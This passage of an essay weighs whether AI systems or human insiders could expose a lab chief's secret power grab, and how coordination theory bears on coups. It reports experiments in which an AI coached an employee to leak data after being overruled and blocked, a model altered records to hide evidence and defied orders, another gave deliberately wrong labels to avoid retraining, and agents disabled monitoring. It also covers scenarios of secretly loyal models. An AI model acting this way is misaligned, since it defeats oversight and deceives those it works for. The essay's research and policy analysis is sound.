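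The fictional company was about to announce that its new model resisted a known attack even when the attacker filled the prompt with 150 examples of bad behaviour. Atlas found a file from an older test in which the model had failed after 15. It refused to help hide the file and raised the matter with the team's leader, then with the person at the top. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that this person was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's real chief executive. He replied that he had seen the evidence and was going ahead, and Atlas accepted his decision.

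The model launched, the employee responsible for the test resigned, and the file disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It sent the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and listed the ways a human could get it out. It warned her about the risks and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower, but it kept coming back with reasons to act. When she agreed, it helped her word a post that looked like an innocent question about methods. Researchers at other labs asked Anthropic to repeat the test.

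This is a single run that the researchers chose because it was striking. They also ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, and the AI itself sent confidential information outside in nine of the 260 runs, none of them with Opus 4.5. They had no reliable way to count how often a model coached an employee, as Atlas did.

Lynch and colleagues classify Atlas's behaviour as a failure, although its concern was legitimate. Lynch told the Bureau that it wasn't clear who would be accountable for the leak, since nobody had told the AI to coach an employee. But a lab could train its systems never to improvise a leak and still let them report to a named outside body through an approved channel. With such a channel, Atlas might not have needed Jenny.

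### Why an AI system's report might fail

An AI system that reads everything will sometimes mistake innocent work for misconduct. Suppose AI systems check a million tasks a week, one of which involves misconduct. If they report 90% of real cases and only 0.1% of innocent ones, officials will receive more than 1,000 false reports for each true one. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that systems should investigate before reporting. If somebody has removed three safety tests, for example, the system should first check whether colleagues approved the change and whether better tests replaced them. The paper also suggests testing how accurate the reports are before anyone relies on them.

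Current systems aren't consistent enough for this. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, an AI agent worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding it from his investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in ways that could hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

A leader who controls a system's training can make sure that it never reports him. The chief executive in the AI Futures scenario uses a version that never refuses a request, and the lab could also sabotage the reporting channel. AI witnesses would therefore be most useful early, when a leader still has to ask an ordinary system to make its successor loyal to him. That system would need a reporting channel that led outside the company and that he couldn't close. Labs have little incentive to create one, because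 false reports could expose their secrets and bring unwarranted investigations, so a law may have to require it.

Even a true report from an AI might not convince anybody. The leader could say that the AI had made a mistake, that an enemy had fed it fabricated evidence, or that it had lied to protect itself. Lynch and colleagues' experiments would give the last claim some support. They asked Claude models to label whether another AI system had followed instructions that it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. When they said that accurate labels would be used to train future systems not to refuse such instructions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, compared with 17% when they reversed the consequence. An official who knew about these results would reasonably want evidence besides the AI's report.

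For that reason, an AI system may be more useful as a source for human whistleblowers than as a witness. If it shows an engineer where the missing logs are, she can check them herself and report what she finds. In the lone-leader version, there would then be one informed insider instead of none, though she would face the usual risks of speaking out.

### What a scenario can establish

The AI Futures scenario shows that a power grab with no informed human is coherent. Anyone who claims that somebody on the staff would *have* to know needs to say which step in the story is impossible. But a story can't show how likely its events are. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, while nobody can reliably check what goals a system has. AI Futures acknowledges that these two assumptions are in tension. The scenario also needs one company to be far ahead and its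 chief executive to want power. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and AI Futures warns readers not to anchor too heavily on the story. A story can also leave out people who would get in the way, such as a security engineer who asks why a search for spies requires switching off the monitors.

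The Atlas test shows that a particular AI system did something at least once, but the researchers had searched for situations that would produce misbehaviour, and the instructions encouraged Atlas to follow its conscience. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to portray AI as dangerous. Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the 2025 experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

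Labs could reduce this guesswork by publishing how many people must approve a change to a model's training, whether the chief executive can overrule them, and how many people can read the monitoring logs. Outsiders could then estimate how many employees a leader would have to persuade, deceive or replace.

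## Whether exposure would stop the attempt

An engineer could convince a regulator and a newspaper that her chief executive was making the lab's models secretly loyal to him, and his attempt might still succeed. Theranos collapsed once people knew the truth, but only because the company depended on others.

### Why the truth ended some frauds

Theranos had little besides other people's belief that its machine worked. Investors, patients and Walgreens gave it money and blood samples because of that belief. Once they learned it was false, each had a selfish reason to stop, whatever the others did. An investor who refused to put in more money kept it even if everyone else continued investing. The courts could then take years to deal with Elizabeth Holmes, because she had no means of resisting them.

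Volkswagen and Facebook had products that worked, and both companies survived exposure. Volkswagen stopped cheating because regulators could refuse to let it sell cars. Nobody had comparable power over Facebook, and its chief executive kept his job.

An AI lab would be more like Volkswagen, since its models would work just as well the day after a disclosure. A power grab depends on deception at first, because a ministry would install a secretly loyal model only if it thought the model was neutral. But once such models controlled weapons and communications, the leader would no longer need to deceive anyone.

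### What a lab still needs from outsiders

A leader without an army of his own depends on suppliers, staff and officials who could stop cooperating. The speeds in this table are rough judgments that apply once somebody has decided to act.

| What the lab needs | Who could withdraw it | How quickly | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The companies that own them | Hours | The owner may be an investor in the lab, and copies of the model may run elsewhere |
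| Electricity | Utilities, probably on official orders | Hours | Some sites have their own generators |
| New chips | Chip designers and manufacturers | Months before the lab feels it | Installed chips keep working |
| Money | Customers, lenders and investors | Days for some customers, months for investors | Cash reserves |
| Staff | The employees themselves | Days | AI systems can do more of their work |
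| Government tolerance | Courts, agencies and legislatures | Days for an emergency order, months or years for a law | Officials may be friendly to the lab or rely on its models |

The owners of the data centres probably have the most power to stop an attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies, which could in principle switch it off the same day. Google DeepMind's parent company owns data centres and designs many of its own chips, so fewer outside suppliers could stop a plot there. Cutting off a major customer on an engineer's word would be an extraordinary step. If she turned out to be wrong, the supplier would have lost billions of dollars in business and would face a lawsuit, so it would probably wait for a court or a government to tell it what to do.

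That order might be hard to get. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and privately circulated in 2026. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would mean proving the whole case again. Wiblin concedes that the company has good reason to fear giving this administration wide discretion. But under rules like these, officials who suspected a power grab would need to know a great deal about it before they could halt training.

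Wiblin thinks staff have influence because the labs fear looking like the bad guys to the people they need to keep and recruit. That influence is strongest in the early stages, while a lab still needs those people.

### Coups as a guess about who will win

Investors could abandon Theranos one at a time, but anyone opposing a leader who might soon control the government may go to prison unless many others do so at the same time. Political scientists have studied this coordination problem in military coups.

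The political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Singh rejects two older theories. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. The other treats it as a kind of election, in which officers support the side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

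Singh therefore sees a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Plotters succeed by convincing officers that nearly all the others have already joined, even if they haven't. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

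The side with more soldiers can lose for the same reason. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take power in the Soviet Union had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey, and they called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

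On this theory, a disclosure matters partly because of what it leads people to expect of one another. If an inspector general, a senator and a general each receive a confidential report, each may believe it and still do nothing, because none knows what the others think. If the same report appears on a front page, each knows that the others have read it. This is a dilemma for insiders, because American whistleblower laws protect confidential reports to officials better than they protect disclosures to the press. An insider might have to start with the safer route and hope that the officials make the matter public.

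The historian Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and that Singh's data begin in 1950, which leaves out important cases in Germany and Japan. In February 1936 young Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think they would win. Then the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and support for it collapsed. Orbach concludes that beliefs and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and announced that they had won, but Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone.

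Both cases give some hope. A lab leader would find it hard to silence every channel, and a single authority that nearly everybody accepts, such as a supreme court, could tell people which side to take. However, AI might give the leader better tools than a television station. Davidson and colleagues describe a military whose officers mostly rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could make it tell all the officers at once that the coup had broad support and was already over.

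### Hidden opposition and false strength

A leader can look much safer than he is. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that he expected the Shah to survive. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such surprises by supposing that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. In his model, a person publicly joins the opposition if:

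F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people whom a person expects to oppose the government openly. F is the benefit of being seen with the opposition, and f is the benefit of being seen with the government. Each benefit grows as that side grows. The person's true opinion is x, which runs from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full opposition. N is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to that opinion.

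The formula leaves out how much the person cares about the outcome, because Kuran assumes that one ordinary person can hardly affect it. That assumption would be wrong for the only engineer who knows about a plot, but it suits the officials, soldiers and suppliers who hear her warning and must decide whether to act on it.

A small change can therefore have a large effect. Suppose ten senior officials privately distrust a lab leader. Two of them would speak against him if one other official already had. The third would wait for two others, the fourth for three, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for nine. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. Then a disclosure makes one of the first two angry enough to speak alone. The second joins, which is enough for the third, and eventually all ten have spoken. But if the leader has frightened the second official into waiting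 for two others, the protest ends with one person.

A disclosure's effect is therefore nearly impossible to predict, even for the leader. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, says that revolutions will keep taking the world by surprise. This makes the theory hard to test, since it can explain a revolution afterwards but can't predict when one will happen. The theory also depends on people privately disliking the ruler. If most officials admired a lab leader who had cured diseases and made the country rich, there might be no hidden opposition for a disclosure to bring into the open.

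The leader also has an interest in looking stronger than he is. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models a government that falls only if enough citizens rise up. The citizens don't know exactly how much resistance the government can withstand, and it uses propaganda to exaggerate its strength. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) studies a similar contest in which the defender can choose any information policy and uses it to keep his opponents from coordinating. A lab leader might do this by telling each agency that the others had already accepted his explanation.

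A truthful disclosure could help the leader in the same way. Suppose an official would gain 20 by resisting a leader who fails, and lose 80 by resisting one who wins. The official should resist only if the leader's chance of failing is above 80%, the point at which the expected gain (20 × 0.8) equals the expected loss (80 × 0.2). If the warning says the plan has barely started, the official might put that chance at 85% and resist. If it says loyal models already run in six ministries, the official might put it at 70% and keep quiet, despite being more alarmed.

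A frightened insider who exaggerates how far a plot has gone therefore spreads the leader's propaganda for him. The insider would help more by saying what the leader doesn't yet control and who has already refused to cooperate, if that is true.

### Early, middle and late exposure

Early in an attempt, exposure could stop the leader without anyone proving what he intended. Suppose he has removed some monitoring and started to alter a model that no one outside the lab uses. The board can dismiss him, cloud providers can cut him off, and the courts work normally. The board could also restore the monitoring and require a second person to approve changes to training. He could back down with little loss by calling it a mistake. Davidson and colleagues think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing the opportunity might be enough. The main risk is that people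 don't believe the warning, which would make the next accuser sound like someone repeating a discredited story.

**Middle.** The loyal model now runs throughout the lab and in some government offices, but people still command the army and the police. Disclosure turns a secret plan into an open contest, and the theories of coordination apply most directly at this stage. The leader may speed up, as the Turkish plotters did. Removing the chief executive wouldn't fix the model, and officials couldn't safely ask the lab's other AI systems to inspect it, since those might be loyal too. They would have to restore a version from before the tampering, so they would need to know when it happened. An insider who could give them that date might be more useful than one who could prove the leader's motives.

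Late in an attempt, once AI systems loyal to a leader control much of the country's force, exposure may reveal the plot without stopping it. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers need people's labour, and Davidson and colleagues warn that AI workers could make such resistance ineffective. But the leader may not control all of the country's forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a disclosure could still matter if it persuaded the remaining human units to act.

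These stages fit a planned seizure better than a slow accumulation of power, in which the country keeps holding elections and an exposed leader might only have to survive some bad press. Davidson and colleagues suggest another reason public anger might matter less over time. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Voters who learned the truth years later might have less power to punish anyone than if they had learned it at the start.

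### How officials responded to the 2026 incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 are a limited test of how quickly American institutions act once a danger at a lab is public. They were accidents, and nobody accused OpenAI's leaders of trying to seize power. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

Congress first responded with inquiries. On 10 September, 51 days after the announcement, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). By the next day, senators from both parties had demanded information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in developing advanced AI, and in early October Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced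 a bill to require AI companies to obtain a public charter, according to Common Dreams.

The White House chose to rely on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He and the leaders of six technology companies also signed an accord on controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the order puts no obligations on companies and that the accord is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and a month later the Justice Department set up its own task force.

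Two regulators used compulsory powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, day 85, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source as saying the agency also planned to question top executives. California's attorney general served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, day 118. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 for each violation, and that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

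OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made only 27 of those cases public, the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP reports, citing NBC News. The difference suggests that officials with legal powers can learn things that press coverage and voluntary reports don't reveal. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI reported in early October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

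Of these official steps, only the senators' inquiries began within two months of OpenAI's announcement, roughly as long as the AI Futures scenario lasts. Nearly four months after the announcement, California was still asking a court to order changes.

An accusation of a coup might get a much faster response. Nobody thought OpenAI's agents were about to overthrow the government, so officials had no reason to treat the matter as an emergency, whereas South Korean lawmakers voted down martial law within hours. However, OpenAI admitted the basic facts about the breach, while a leader accused of a power grab would deny everything, and investigators would have to establish what happened before they could argue about what to do. The dates from 2026 are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary oversight of a company that admits the facts, but we can learn little from them about how officials would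 handle soldiers or drones in the streets.

### Officials who ignore the warning, help the leader or replace him

All of this assumes that officials want to stop the leader. In the AI Futures scenario, officials decide that the rivals' complaints come from envy. South Korea's government called Kim Min-seok's warning about martial law propaganda. A warning about hidden loyalties in software would be even easier to dismiss as fantasy.

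Officials may also be on the leader's side. The 2026 accord shows how close labs and a government can be, though it is not evidence of a plot. A president who had publicly trusted a chief executive's promises would be embarrassed to believe the chief executive's accuser. The companies in turn need the president for government contracts, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The article also predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings over the previous two years. If one institution ignores a complaint, a rival institution can still pursue it. But if an accusation becomes a partisan dispute, half the country may reject it without looking at the evidence.

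Official hostility to a lab could be a problem too. Wiblin describes some Trump administration officials as extremely hostile to Anthropic, and thinks they would use broad powers over AI to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. These officials might respond quickly to an accusation against Anthropic's leaders, whether or not it was true.

The worst possibility is that officials keep the system. An insider who proves that a lab's model passes every security test while obeying one man also shows the government that such a model can be built. An ambitious president could remove the chief executive, tell the public the danger was over, and order the lab to change whom the model obeys. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president and a few officials keep the most advanced hacking tools to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the military's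 robots, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law.

Wiblin argues that the most dangerous arrangement is to give control of AI companies to the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence services. He would rather leave some power to halt a lab with the states, or at least let state attorneys general go to the federal court themselves. An insider could follow the same reasoning and report to several bodies that don't answer to the same person, such as a state attorney general and members of both parties on a congressional committee. If they all had the evidence, they could insist on jointly supervising the removal of the loyal model, so that no single official could quietly keep it.
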